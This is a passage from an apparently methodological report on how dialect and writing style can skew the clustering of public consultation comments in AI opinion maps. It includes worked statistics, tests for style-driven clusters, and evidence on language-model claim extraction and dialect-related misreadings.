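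The clearest evidence that people change their language for political reasons comes from Ukraine. In *The Russian war in Ukraine increased Ukrainian language use on social media*, Racek, Davidson and colleagues analysed 4,453,341 tweets from 62,712 users between January 2020 and October 2022. They separated changes in who was tweeting from changes in which language the same people used. The move from Russian to Ukrainian had begun before the full-scale invasion, sped up sharply when it started and came mainly from individual users changing their language. More than half of the users who had tweeted in Russian moved towards Ukrainian, according to Euromaidan Press' *Study* (2024). The researchers conjecture that the motive was political and that users wanted to distance themselves from Russia, according to *War changes language*, a summary from LMU, the Munich university where several of them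 work.

Changing dialect or register is a much smaller shift than changing language, but writers can also use a dialect to show allegiance. In *What does the Scots language have to do with Scottish identity?*, Iosad (2016) discusses an edition of the National, a pro-independence newspaper, that was printed partly in Scots. The editors clearly chose to use Scots. But an allegiance doesn't determine a person's position on every proposal, and someone who writes in Scots out of loyalty to Scotland may be for or against a higher bus fare.

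### Dialect, place and voting

Research on German dialects shows how shared circumstances can connect style with politics. In *Wealth of Tongues*, Ziblatt, Hilbig and Bischof used a 24-question online quiz about regional words and grammar, answered by about 725,000 people who gave their home town. For each county, they counted how many of the most common answers differed from standard German. They compared this count with the county's 2017 vote for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party.

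An increase of one standard deviation in dialect distance was associated with an AfD vote share 0.78 percentage points higher, or 1.17 points higher with controls for differences between states and for local conditions such as wages and unemployment. The average AfD vote share was about 13.4%. Without the controls, dialect distance accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in vote share between counties.

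Ziblatt and colleagues attribute the link to a long history of exclusion in regions far from the centre of national life. People in counties with stronger dialects placed themselves lower on a scale of social status, even when their income and education were similar, and were more likely to say that the people, not political elites, should make policy. The study can't establish that this history caused the votes, but it suggests that dialect may indicate a grievance worth hearing about.

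The link also depended on the issue. It was absent in 2013, when the AfD was known mainly for opposing the euro, and appeared by 2017, when the party was campaigning against immigration. The dialects hardly changed in those four years. Even if a pipeline learns from one consultation that dialect writers tend to oppose something, there is no good reason to expect the same in the next.

In a separate survey that asked individuals about their own speech, AfD support was correlated with using a dialect at work but not with being able to speak one. The survey covered only 30% of German counties, so it can only be loosely compared with the main results. It is still relevant to consultations, because writing to a public body, like speaking at work, is fairly formal. People who write to the council in dialect may differ politically from those who speak it at home but write to the council in standard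 English.

Elsewhere, language and political attitudes are only weakly related. For *A francophone political culture?*, Mueller, Dardanelli and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Canada, Belgium, Switzerland and France and found only small differences within countries between French speakers and others. A difference in language may therefore carry little information about opinion, even though it would dominate many embeddings.

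### Two hundred dialect writers among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people comment on a proposal. Of the 200 who write in a dialect, 70% support it, compared with 45% of the other 800.

| | Support | Oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Standard English | 360 | 440 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The correlation between style and stance is

(140 × 440 − 60 × 360) / √(200 × 800 × 500 × 500) = 0.2

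Even a gap of 25 percentage points does little to help predict what any one person thinks. The best guess from style alone is that every dialect writer supports the proposal and everyone else opposes it. That guess is right for 140 + 440 = 580 of the 1,000 people, while guessing the same stance for everyone is right for 500. An official who labelled the dialect group "supporters" and the other group "opponents" would be wrong about 60 of the 200 people in the first group and 360 of the 800 in the second.

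The correlation also has little effect on the clusters. In the earlier worked example with a fully shared dialect shift, k-means split the comments by dialect although dialect and stance were unrelated. If the dialect shift is at right angles to the stance shift, then with the same distances and the numbers in this table, a split by dialect removes 0.0266 of variance and a split by stance removes 0.0260. K-means therefore still separates people by dialect because of the size of the dialect shift, and the resulting groups differ in opinion because dialect and stance are correlated.

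### The dispute over whether style should count

That 25-point gap is a reason to keep style in the analysis. The 500 to 500 total hides one community's different view of the proposal. Perhaps the dialect writers live in a part of the city that would lose its evening buses without the extra money. An official who notices them as a group can find out why they support the proposal and whether its design suits them. Removing style to tidy the map may also remove some of this difference in opinion, and methods for erasing style from embeddings carry the same risk.

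The argument for discounting style is that clustering by it assigns people views they did not state. The 60 dialect writers who oppose the proposal explained why, and a label based on their neighbours' views contradicts what they wrote. They are also a minority within a minority, so if the map hides their reasons, officials are unlikely to hear them from anyone else.

One reply is that style could help when software is unsure what a comment means. A short calculation shows how rarely style should outweigh the comment itself. Suppose the software identifies the stance correctly in a share a of comments, whatever the writer's stance or style. If it reads a dialect comment as opposed, the probability that the writer is really a supporter is

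0.7(1 − a) / [0.7(1 − a) + 0.3a]

If the software is 90% accurate, the probability that its reading is wrong, given the writer's dialect, is 21%, so it should keep the reading. That probability exceeds one half only when accuracy is below 70%. Software that inaccurate needs replacing, and guessing opinions from the writer's dialect would only hide its errors.

Software can infer people's politics from conversations about other subjects, so the concern about unstated views is more than hypothetical. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's guesses about users tended to be better for subjects whose language was closer to political language, with a correlation of 0.565. Because a writer's style stays largely the same across subjects, this suggests that the guesses relied at least partly on what people were discussing. The evidence is ambiguous,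 because politically active people also influence how a subject is discussed.

The argument for keeping style concerns differences between groups, and the argument for discounting it concerns what officials may conclude about a person, so both can be right. They conflict on an opinion map because style and disagreement both affect the distance between two participants' dots. An analyst can avoid the conflict by identifying each person's stance without using style, then comparing stances between groups.

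### Asking people which group they belong to

A consultation can make that comparison by adding an optional question to its form, such as which language or dialect people use at home, and reporting the results by answer. In the example, the report would state that 140 of the 200 people who declared the dialect support the proposal and 60 oppose it. This makes the community visible while still recording its 60 opponents as opponents, and it doesn't require software to infer who belongs to the community.

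This largely answers the objection about unstated views, provided that the report gives counts on both sides. A headline such as "dialect speakers back the plan" would bring the problem back. The counts also depend on knowing each person's stance. If software infers those stances from the comments and misreads dialect, the totals for the dialect group will be wrong, so it is safer to ask people directly whether they are for or against.

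Self-declared groups are less reliable for revealing distinct communities. Some people won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 140 of 200 dialect speakers support a proposal. If 100 of the supporters declare their dialect but only 20 of the 60 opponents do, the report will show 83% support among dialect speakers instead of 70%. The wording of the question also matters. In the German survey, asking whether people could speak a dialect would have shown no political difference, but asking whether they used it at work would have. Reporting very small groups may also identify their members, for example when a table shows three people by dialect and district.

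A form also leaves out any community that its designers didn't think of, and posts collected from X come with no form. In these cases, a cluster based on style may still be a useful reason to look more closely. An official who notices 30 similar comments from one housing estate can read them and contact residents there. This use of style is legitimate as long as the official doesn't treat the cluster as a count of opinions.

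### How the question decides what counts as style

Where style ends and content begins depends on what a consultation asks, although these arguments assume the two are separate. In a consultation on bus fares, Billy's use of dialect is style. But the Scottish Government has also consulted on Gaelic, Scots and a Scottish languages bill, and published a Scots version of the analysis, *Scottish Languages Bill (Scots version)*. A response to that consultation written in Scots is some evidence that people use the language in writing and want to use it with public bodies. Rewriting the response in standard English before analysis would remove that evidence.

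Tone raises the same difficulty. Anger makes no difference to a count of who is for or against a fare rise, but a team looking for the most urgent complaints would want to keep information about it. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) look for features of a text that affect an outcome such as course enrolment, and write that the right definition of content and style "depends on the application". Researchers who build style embeddings usually count positive or negative sentiment as style, but changing praise to criticism also changes what a review claims.

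Researchers who use a ready-made style model still have to decide what counts as style and what counts as content. Wibisono and Wang tested two existing style embeddings on reviews of food and drink, treating the item as content and the positive or negative adjective as style. A classifier could tell from the style embeddings alone whether a review was about food or drink, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.96. Their own method reduced the accuracy to 0.52, about the level of guessing, but they first had to specify which part was content, and the reviews were much simpler than real comments.

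They also point out that if every positive review were about food and every negative one about drink, it would be difficult or impossible to separate sentiment from subject, whatever definitions were used. The earlier bus-fare consultation comes close to this, because all 30 people who write like Billy oppose the rise. An analyst can't tell from those 30 comments how much of their distance from the supporters' comments comes from dialect and how much from disagreement. To find out, the analyst would need comments in the same dialect from people who support the rise, or standard English versions of the 30 comments that make the same points.

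## Testing whether a cluster is held together by style

An analyst can test whether style holds a cluster together by checking whether its members write more alike than chance would explain, and whether this is still true among people who take the same side. The second check needs comments in each style from both sides, which the bus-fare consultation lacks.

### A cluster of 40 among 400 comments

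Suppose a consultation draws 400 comments, 220 for a proposal and 180 against. Of the 400, 80 are nonstandard, meaning they depart from standard written English through dialect, informal register, second-language features or spelling. One cluster contains 40 comments, 30 of them nonstandard.

| | Nonstandard | Standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Outside it | 50 | 310 | 360 |
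| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

If style had nothing to do with the grouping, about 20% of the cluster, or 8 comments, would be nonstandard. The odds that a comment is nonstandard are 3 to 1 inside the cluster and about 1 to 6 outside it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of (30 × 310)/(10 × 50) = 18.6, where 1 would mean no association between style and cluster membership.

The cluster has 22 comments for the proposal and 18 against. That is 55% in favour, the same as in the whole set, so membership of the cluster doesn't help predict a comment's stance. Since membership does strongly predict how a comment's author writes, the comments seem to be grouped by style.

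This isn't proof, because both sides may be discussing the same subject. If people who write nonstandard English mention early-morning buses more often than others do, a cluster about those buses could produce the same figures. The analyst should therefore read the 40 comments and note what each is about. How each comment arrived is also worth recording, since Fan and colleagues found that the source of a text can dominate the clusters.

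A split of 38 against and 2 for would point towards opinion, because 40 comments picked at random would include about 18 from opponents. But style could still play a part. Even if opponents wrote all 80 nonstandard comments, those would be only 44% of the opponents' comments, so 38 of their comments picked without regard to style would include about 17 nonstandard ones, fewer than the 30 in the cluster.

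A shared reason could explain the rest. Suppose 45 people oppose the proposal because it would end the only bus to an early shift, and 33 of them write nonstandard English. Suppose also that the cluster contains 38 of the 45, and that 28 of those 38 (74%) write nonstandard English, as do 5 of the 7 outside it (71%). Among people who give this reason, style hardly affects who is in the cluster, so the reason is the better explanation.

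### The procedure

Real styles differ in many ways at once, and a yes-or-no label for nonstandard writing misses most of them. The full procedure replaces the label with stylometric features, which are measurable properties of writing:

1. Record each comment's stance, preferably from a tick-box on the form. Otherwise, ask people to label the comments without showing them the clusters.
2. Compute the features from the original comments, even if the pipeline embedded restated claims.
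3. For each cluster, train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict from the features alone whether a comment belongs to it.
4. Score the classifier on comments held out of its training. Keep all of one person's comments together, in either the training set or the held-out set, so that the classifier can't succeed by recognising individuals.
5. Train another classifier on the stance labels alone and score it on the same held-out comments.
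6. Repeat steps 3 and 4 using only supporters, then only opponents.
7. Run a permutation test. Shuffle the cluster labels among comments with the same stance, then train and score the style classifier again. Do this 999 times and count how often the shuffled data scores at least as well as the real data.

The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 1,000. If people submitted several comments each, the shuffling should move each person's comments as a block.

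Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a classifier that labels every comment "not in the cluster" is right for 90% of the 400 comments. Balanced accuracy averages the share of members and the share of non-members that the classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. In the example, the nonstandard label alone scores (30/40 + 310/360)/2 = 0.81, and stance alone scores 0.50. With the 38-to-2 split, stance alone would score 0.78. The two scores would then be too close to show whether style or stance holds the cluster together, so step 6 is necessary.

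Suppose nonstandard writing is equally common on both sides. The comparison within each stance might then look like this:

| Stance | Comments in the cluster | Nonstandard, expected | Nonstandard, found | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 22 | 4.4 | 17 | 21.5 |
| Against | 18 | 3.6 | 13 | 15.7 |

The association is strong on both sides, so a difference in stance can't explain it. Shuffling would put about 8 nonstandard comments in the cluster, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The cluster has 30, which 999 shuffles would almost certainly never reach, so the p-value would be 0.001, the lowest that 999 shuffles can give.

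### Choosing features that leave out the topic

Rivera Soto and colleagues note that there is no agreed set of stylometric features. Most of the usual ones can also pick up something other than style:

| Feature | Example | What else it may record |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | rate of "of" or "would" | stance, through "not" |
| Part-of-speech sequences | pronoun, verb, noun | a tagger's mistakes on dialect |
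| Length | words per sentence | how many points the writer makes |
| Spelling variation | share of words missing from a dictionary | place names |
| Punctuation and capitals | exclamation marks per sentence | anger about the proposal |
| Dialect markers | "-nae" endings | meaning carried by dialect grammar |

The word "not" is a function word, but it should come off the list because it is the main clue to whether Ann or Clare wants the fare to rise. Names of people and places should also come off.

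*Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of features can matter when identifying the native language of people writing in English. A logistic regression that used only function words, sequences of three parts of speech and sentence length was right for 55.3% of learners' essays, compared with 9% for guessing among the eleven languages. Its accuracy was still 50.9% on essays that answered a question absent from the training data.

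A neural network that could use every word was right for 52.5% of Reddit posts from Europe-related forums but only 25.7% of posts from other forums, where the topics were unfamiliar. The words most typical of Finnish writers included "sauna" and "Nokia". The two classifiers worked on different collections, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the drop shows how easily a classifier can learn topic instead of style.

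Ordinary held-out comments don't reveal this problem, because they contain the same link between topic and style as the training comments. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied the strength of that link using English translations of the Bible. They measured it with

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a passage comes from and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows which passage it is. At α = 0, the two translations contribute entirely different passages, so content gives away the answer. At α = 1, they contribute the same passages, so only style can.

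A classifier trained at α = 0 had 94.9% accuracy on new text at α = 0 but only 55.3% at α = 1, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained at α = 1 had between 85% and 89% accuracy at every level of α. The first classifier had learned almost nothing about style, which could not be seen from its 94.9% accuracy on held-out text.

A useful cluster differs from the others in content, so features that reflect topic will predict almost any cluster. One check is to run the classifier on clusters of standard English comments about different subjects. If it predicts those just as well, its success on the suspected cluster is weak evidence that style holds that cluster together. Comparing comments that share a subject as well as a side brings the test closer to α = 1, but leaves fewer comments in each comparison.

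### Using StyleDistance

An analyst can also replace the hand-picked features with a style embedding, a vector from a model trained to place texts close together when their authors write alike. *STYLEDISTANCE* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name, trained on synthetic sentence pairs. GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs for each of 40 style features, such as formal tone, contractions and misspellings. The two sentences in a pair say nearly the same thing, but only one has the feature. Human annotators judged the labels correct 92% of the time.

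The training program combines these sentences into triplets. For the active voice, a triplet could be:

- anchor: "The council raised the fare."
- positive: "My neighbour repaired the fence."
- negative: "The fare was raised by the council."

The anchor and the positive share a style but not a subject, while the negative repeats the anchor's content in another style. (In half of the triplets, the negative restates the positive instead.) The loss for one triplet is

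L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

where f gives the vectors of the anchor a, positive p and negative n. The loss reaches zero only when the squared distance from the anchor to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by at least 0.1. A model that relied on shared words would place the council sentences together and incur a high loss.

The training only partly succeeded. Patel and colleagues tested whether StyleDistance would match a text to one in the same style on another subject, rather than to a paraphrase in a different style. It did so in 29% of cases on average, compared with 22% for the best earlier model. The figure was 72% for formality but only 12% for digits used in place of letters. When the options included no such paraphrase, the average was 87%. The vectors therefore record style, but content usually outweighs it when the two conflict.

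StyleDistance scored 44% on Rivera Soto and colleagues' broader test, but that test partly overlaps with StyleDistance's training data. Without the overlapping collections, its lead over the next family of models, CISR, shrinks from 12 points to about 2.

It is unclear how well the model handles Glasgow dialect. None of the 40 features is a dialect, although several, such as misspellings and contractions, overlap with features of dialect. When Patel and colleagues trained a version only on synthetic examples and left out everything related to the features in the test, its score fell from 31% to 18%.

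Content that remains in the vectors, known as content leakage, can cause false alarms. If the people in a cluster all mention early shifts and low pay, StyleDistance may place them close together partly because they use the same words. An analyst who attributes this closeness entirely to style will report a style confound when the people actually share a grievance. The check on standard English clusters applies here too, and the score on those clusters gives a baseline for how much leakage to expect.

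Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, used StyleDistance to group students' forum posts by style. They chose it over three alternatives because it best separated pairs of posts by the same student from pairs by different students. Students often post repeatedly about the same course, so this test may partly reward a model for picking up topic rather than style. Li, Xu and colleagues also warn that their HDBSCAN clusters could change with the random seed, so anyone comparing style clusters with the groups on an opinion map should use several seeds.

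### Errors in dialect labels

Labelling thousands of comments by hand is expensive, so an analyst may want a program that detects dialect, but its labels can be uncertain. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett et al., 2016) presents a model for African American English on Twitter. The model gives each message a probability, and the team selected messages above 0.8 for some of its tests. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the team inferred the probable dialect from users' locations, then checked that the resulting groups of tweets differed in sounds and grammar as linguists would expect. This check supports the labels for large groups but doesn't give an error rate for one short comment. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) adds that messages with no words in the model's vocabulary get no usable score, which could happen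 with a very short comment in unfamiliar spelling.

Random errors in detecting nonstandard writing can hide a style confound. Suppose a program detects 80% of nonstandard comments and wrongly flags 10% of standard ones. In the 400-comment example, it would flag 25 of the 40 comments in the cluster and 71 of the 360 outside it, and the odds ratio would drop from 18.6 to 6.8. That is still large, but the same errors could cause a weaker association to go undetected.

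Errors related to content can create a false association. A program that learned dialect from users' locations may treat local place names as signs of dialect. It could then flag 40 standard English comments about one Glasgow bus route, making a cluster based on the route look like one based on style. People who know the dialect can estimate both kinds of error by labelling a sample of comments from inside and outside the cluster, without being told which comments are from the cluster.

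### Small clusters, many clusters and thresholds

A classifier trained on a small cluster can use only a few features. Rivera Soto and colleagues' function-word list has 390 words and 69 phrases, far too many for a cluster of 40 unless the analyst strongly restricts the classifier's weights. For a cluster of 12, it's usually better to count one or two features chosen in advance and read all the comments.

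Testing many clusters also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if style has no effect. Dividing the 5% level by the 20 tests gives a stricter level of 0.25%, and 999 shuffles are enough to test at that level. In the example, a cluster of 40 would then need at least 16 nonstandard comments to count as unusual, and a cluster of 12 would need at least 8. A small cluster can therefore be half nonstandard without being flagged, even though only one comment in five is expected to be. An analyst who tries several maps has to divide by the total number of clusters on all of them.

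In a very large consultation, trivial differences can be mistaken for findings. If 20% of 10,000 comments are nonstandard, but 23% of the comments in a cluster of 2,000 are, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. However, the odds ratio is only 1.25, and few people would call that a cluster based on style.

No agreed threshold separates a harmless association from a serious one. A reasonable approach is to set a threshold before looking at the results and to publish the style score, the stance score and the odds ratios within each stance, so that readers can apply their own threshold. A cluster with a high style score may still be useful, since people who share a dialect may also share a view.

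### Rewriting comments and embedding them again

All these tests measure association. To test whether style caused a comment's placement, an analyst can change the style, keep the claim and see whether the comment moves to another cluster. With k-means, the analyst rewrites each nonstandard comment in standard English, embeds the new version with the same model and finds the nearest existing cluster centre. If the pipeline uses UMAP before clustering, the new vector has to go through the same fitted UMAP model.

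Rewriting can move a comment to another cluster for reasons unrelated to dialect, so the test needs a control in which the language model that translates the comments also paraphrases them in their original dialect. Suppose 21 of the cluster's 30 nonstandard comments leave it after translation into standard English. If only 3 leave in the control, the change of style probably accounts for about 18 of the moves. If 19 leave in the control, the placements were unstable to begin with.

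The result depends on the quality of the rewriting. Wibisono and Wang note that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic or meaning, so someone who knows the dialect should check each pair. The language model may also fail to produce the intended style. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French*, a classifier correctly identified 97% of held-out passages by three French authors, but it recognised the intended author in only 76% of Mistral's imitations and 56% of GPT-4o's. Guessing would give 33%. If the rewriting changed the style only partly, the test would underestimate the effect of style.

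### Audits of deployed maps

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no audit that tested a deployed opinion map for the influence of writing style. The search didn't cover government reports or developers' own records, so unpublished or less visible audits may exist.

The closest study is about Polis, which groups people by their votes, so the study doesn't directly address style. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants and tried to reproduce their groups from the exported votes. The number of groups matched in 70 of the 112 conversations where a comparison was possible. Recalculation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9, and Gelauff could not recover who had been in which group. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive and starts each update from the last one, but the export includes only the final state. Gelauff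 doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better.

An outside audit of a text-based map could fail in the same way. To rerun the tests, an auditor needs the original comments, the group assigned to each one, the embedding model's exact version, the settings and the random seeds. Publishing the comments may breach the writers' privacy, even with names removed. Li and colleagues designed their rewriting method for a similar problem with student posts, and it is meant to hide each individual's style while keeping the group's. They did not test it on consultations, and its small style changes could weaken the signal an auditor is looking for. The operator could instead publish each comment's stance, group and stylometric features without the text. An auditor could then run the classifier tests but could not rewrite the comments, and a detailed set of features might still identify a writer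 whose other work is public.

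## Extracting claims with a language model before embedding

When a pipeline extracts claims, the embedding model receives a language model's restatement in standard English instead of the original comment. This can remove much of the distance that dialect puts between Ann's and Billy's vectors, but it makes the map depend on whether the language model restated Billy's comment accurately.

### One comment, step by step

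Another resident, Dana, writes in African American English: "I don't want no fare rise. The 14 be late, and can't nobody on my shift get in on time." Extraction might handle her comment as follows:

1. The organisers write a prompt. It could tell the model to list each separate point, state it as one standard English sentence that makes sense alone, keep the writer's position and copy the words that support it.
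2. The model splits the comment into three points, about the fare, the bus and the shift. In Kouchou AI, according to 江盛 and colleagues, users can change how finely the model splits comments by editing the prompt.
3. The model restates each point and adds what Dana left unsaid, such as that "the 14" is a bus.
4. The program stores each claim with its source quote and a code for the comment it came from.
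5. The embedding model turns each claim, without the quote, into a vector.

The table shows a faithful restatement of each point and a misreading of it.

| Dana's words | Faithful restatement | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want no fare rise" | The bus fare should not go up. | The bus fare should go up. |
| "The 14 be late" | The number 14 bus is usually late. | The number 14 bus is late today. |
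| "can't nobody on my shift get in on time" | Nobody on the writer's shift can get to work on time. | Somebody on the writer's shift can get to work on time. |

The first and third misreadings come from treating two negatives as cancelling out, and the second comes from missing that "be" marks a habit. A capable model will probably get such short sentences right most of the time. When it gets one wrong, the output is still fluent standard English, so nothing about it looks wrong.

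Talk to the City uses a different order, which Turan and McKenzie describe in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (2024). A language model first reads all the responses and writes a two-level list of topics. It then extracts claims under those topics and merges equivalent claims. This may make rare points easier to lose, because a point that only a few people make may have no topic on the list.

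### How much style restating can remove

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. The system summarises each conversation, embeds the summary and groups the embeddings with k-means. One example conversation, from a public collection, begins "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". Clio summarises it as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a large language model. The summary preserves the request without the original's omissions and unusual grammar.

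The prompt determines what information the model keeps from each text. Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question put to the summarising model affects which conversations end up close together. Their examples include asking about the overall topic of a conversation and about the user's prompting style. Asking about prompting style would group people by how they write.

In the earlier worked example, the squared distance between the dialect and standard means was 0.16, and k-means split the comments by dialect. If restating the comments reduced that squared distance to 0.04, a split by dialect would remove 0.0064 of variance, about a quarter of what a split by stance removes.

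But restating can also bring the two sides closer together, since "The bus fare should go up" and "The bus fare should not go up" are near-copies. In the earlier worked example, when the two sides were as similar as Adeola's near-copies, about a sixth of the dialect's squared shift was enough for k-means to split by dialect, so restating would have to remove most of that shift. A prompt that keeps each position together with its reason should help, since opponents and supporters usually give different reasons. Splitting comments very finely separates positions from their reasons and makes the problem worse.

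Clio's main test suggests that it identifies topics well. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages, with varied tone and length. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

This doesn't show that the summaries stopped Clio from grouping by language. Clio formed small clusters and then assigned each to a subject. If it had put Georgian and English questions about investment in separate small clusters, it would still have assigned both to the right subject, and the score would have been the same. The subjects were also as different as investment and theology, so the test is weak evidence of whether Clio can separate two sides of one proposal.

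### Comparing raw and extracted text

The best test of extraction would be to cluster the same comments with and without it. Tamkin and colleagues' validation doesn't include a run on the raw conversations. The AI Objectives Institute's process card gives no results for its planned comparison with simpler methods.

A team that already stores source quotes could run the comparison cheaply by embedding three versions of each comment with the same model:

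- the whole comment
- the source quotes, in the writer's own words
- the restated claims

Comparing the quotes with the claims separates the effect of splitting comments from the effect of restating them. If the quotes still group by dialect but the claims don't, restating removed the grouping. The team would have to measure style from the original comments, because the restated claims are all written in a similar style. It would also have to check each claim's stance against the original comment, because a prompt that removed participants' opinions along with their style would otherwise appear to have worked.

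### What the language model can lose

That could easily happen if the prompt asks what a comment is about. "The writer discusses the proposed bus fare rise" accurately describes Ann's, Billy's and Clare's comments, but it would give all three the same vector.

Models can also change what kind of statement a person made. At workshops on AI in Taiwan, one participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital visits by patients. Another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people accompanying them. In one version of the report, Talk to the City combined these questions into one claim, a tentative prediction that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. Turan and McKenzie cite this as an example of a model conflating ideas that only partly overlap.

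Summaries can easily lose emphasis too. In another of the Clio examples, a user asked why their team in an online game would want ranked matches when the top teams were online, compared with when they weren't. The user mocked the obvious answer, "skill improvement", by writing it in alternating capitals. The summary drops the mockery, which is probably harmless, but it also drops the comparison the user asked about. In a consultation, a summary could similarly turn fury about a cancelled bus into a mild preference for better services. Turan and McKenzie warn that training a model to be less offensive may also bias how it represents people's opinions.

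The most serious loss they report is the omission of one woman's story. They used Talk to the City on interviews with people in Michigan, most of whom had been in prison. The woman could not find housing after her release and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. The tool's report contained a claim that people need better access to housing, but no version listed her story among the supporting quotes.

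The number of extracted claims doesn't show whether the model missed any. In the Hiroshima survey, the model extracted only about 1.08 claims per answer. This may be because nearly everyone made a single point, or because the model dropped points from the longer answers.

Reversed claims can be just as hard to see in the totals. In the earlier example of 200 dialect writers, 140 support a proposal and 60 oppose it. If the model reverses one comment in ten on each side, it records 132 supporters and 68 opponents. Each total changes by only 8 because the errors partly cancel, but 20 people are recorded as holding the opposite view. If the errors come from a construction that mainly opponents use, such as "I don't want no fare rise", they don't cancel. Reversing one opponent in ten and no supporters gives 146 supporters and 54 opponents.

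### Measured error rates

In the Michigan project, 12 people gave about eight hours of video interviews, and GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from them. Each participant then reviewed the claims from their own interview. Turan and McKenzie report that the participants flagged 26 claims, or 4.91%:

| Reason for the flag | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or other request for removal | 15 | 2.8% |
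| Inaccurate | 7 | 1.3% |
| Under the wrong topic | 4 | 0.8% |

Only 7 claims misrepresented what someone had said, which is a good result for long, informal speech. However, the participants judged only the claims the model produced, so the 1.3% doesn't include points it missed. All 26 flags came from six of the 12 people. The other six may have had flawless claims or may have read less critically. Turan and McKenzie don't break the errors down by dialect, and 12 people would be too few for a reliable comparison.

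The AI Objectives Institute gives a less favourable figure for its reports in general, saying that up to 10% of extracted opinions repeat others or are placed under the wrong topic. It also notes that the model used the word "convict" in the Michigan report, against the community's norms, so a claim can be accurate and still describe people in words they reject.

For Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had raters compare 200 conversations with their summaries. Half of the conversations were chosen at random, and half came from those that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The raters judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. A summary of a resident's long letter about fares, late buses and a missing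 route could likewise leave out one of the complaints.

These two error rates aren't comparable, because one is for single claims that the speakers checked and the other is for whole summaries that outsiders checked. Each tool's developers also ran its evaluation. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that there is no standard way to evaluate extraction even in fact-checking, where it is common.

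### Sentiment labels for African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether language models judge the same message differently when its dialect changes. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, translate 17,495 tweets from African American English into Standard American English and then back. They dropped 16 tweets whose translation failed. Six other models then labelled all three versions of each of the remaining 17,479 tweets positive, negative or neutral.

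A different label for the standard version could mean that the translation had changed the message. To reduce this problem, the researchers also looked only at translation-stable posts, meaning those where a model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. They took these from a sample of 2,000 that native speakers had checked, and kept only posts whose back-translation the speakers found natural. They then measured how often the label for the standard version matched:

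P(original = standard | original = back-translation)

The table shows how often it did not match.

| Model | Different label, all posts | Different label, translation-stable posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.1% | 13.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.2% | 47.5% |

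So for 13% to 48% of translation-stable posts, the predicted sentiment depended on the dialect. The top of that range is less reliable, because the published scores imply that the last two models gave the two dialect versions the same label only about half the time, compared with over 90% for the others. The filter can't remove this inconsistency. A model that picked one of three labels at random would sometimes give both dialect versions the same label by chance, and would then give the standard version a different label two-thirds of the time. The 13% to 21% for the first four models is therefore better evidence of a dialect effect.

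Even those figures are only indirect evidence about extraction. Sentiment can differ from stance, since Clare could be furious about late buses and support the fare rise for that reason. When two labels differ, the measure doesn't show which one is right, so the standard version may be the one that was misread. Choosing one of three labels also forces a decision on borderline posts, while a restatement can preserve mixed feelings.

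A separate check in the study suggests that many changes of label may be mild. A small classifier made for tweets gave the original and standard versions different labels for 18.6% of posts, but only 2.5% of posts switched between positive and negative. The other changes were to or from neutral. The classifier also rated 25% of the standard versions positive, compared with 19% of the originals. Either it rated the same content less positively when written in dialect, or the translation softened the tweets. If the translation softened them, extraction could do the same to residents' comments in a consultation.

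Gemini's translations are closer to extraction than the labels are, because translation and extraction both restate dialect in standard English. Three native speakers judged whether the translations preserved the meaning, and all three agreed on 91.3% of the sample. That figure measures agreement among the speakers, not the share of translations they judged faithful, though that share was probably high.

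The study also found that all six models assigned higher probability to standard English continuations of a tweet, even when it began in African American English. The preference was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", but this doesn't show that the models misinterpreted the negatives. The finding suggests that models extracting claims will readily write them in standard English, whatever the dialect of the input.

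### Giving each participant equal weight

Extraction can give more influence on the map to people who write a lot. Suppose 60 people oppose the fare rise and make one claim each, while 40 support it and make three claims each. Supporters then have 120 of the 180 dots, or 67%, although they are 40% of the participants.
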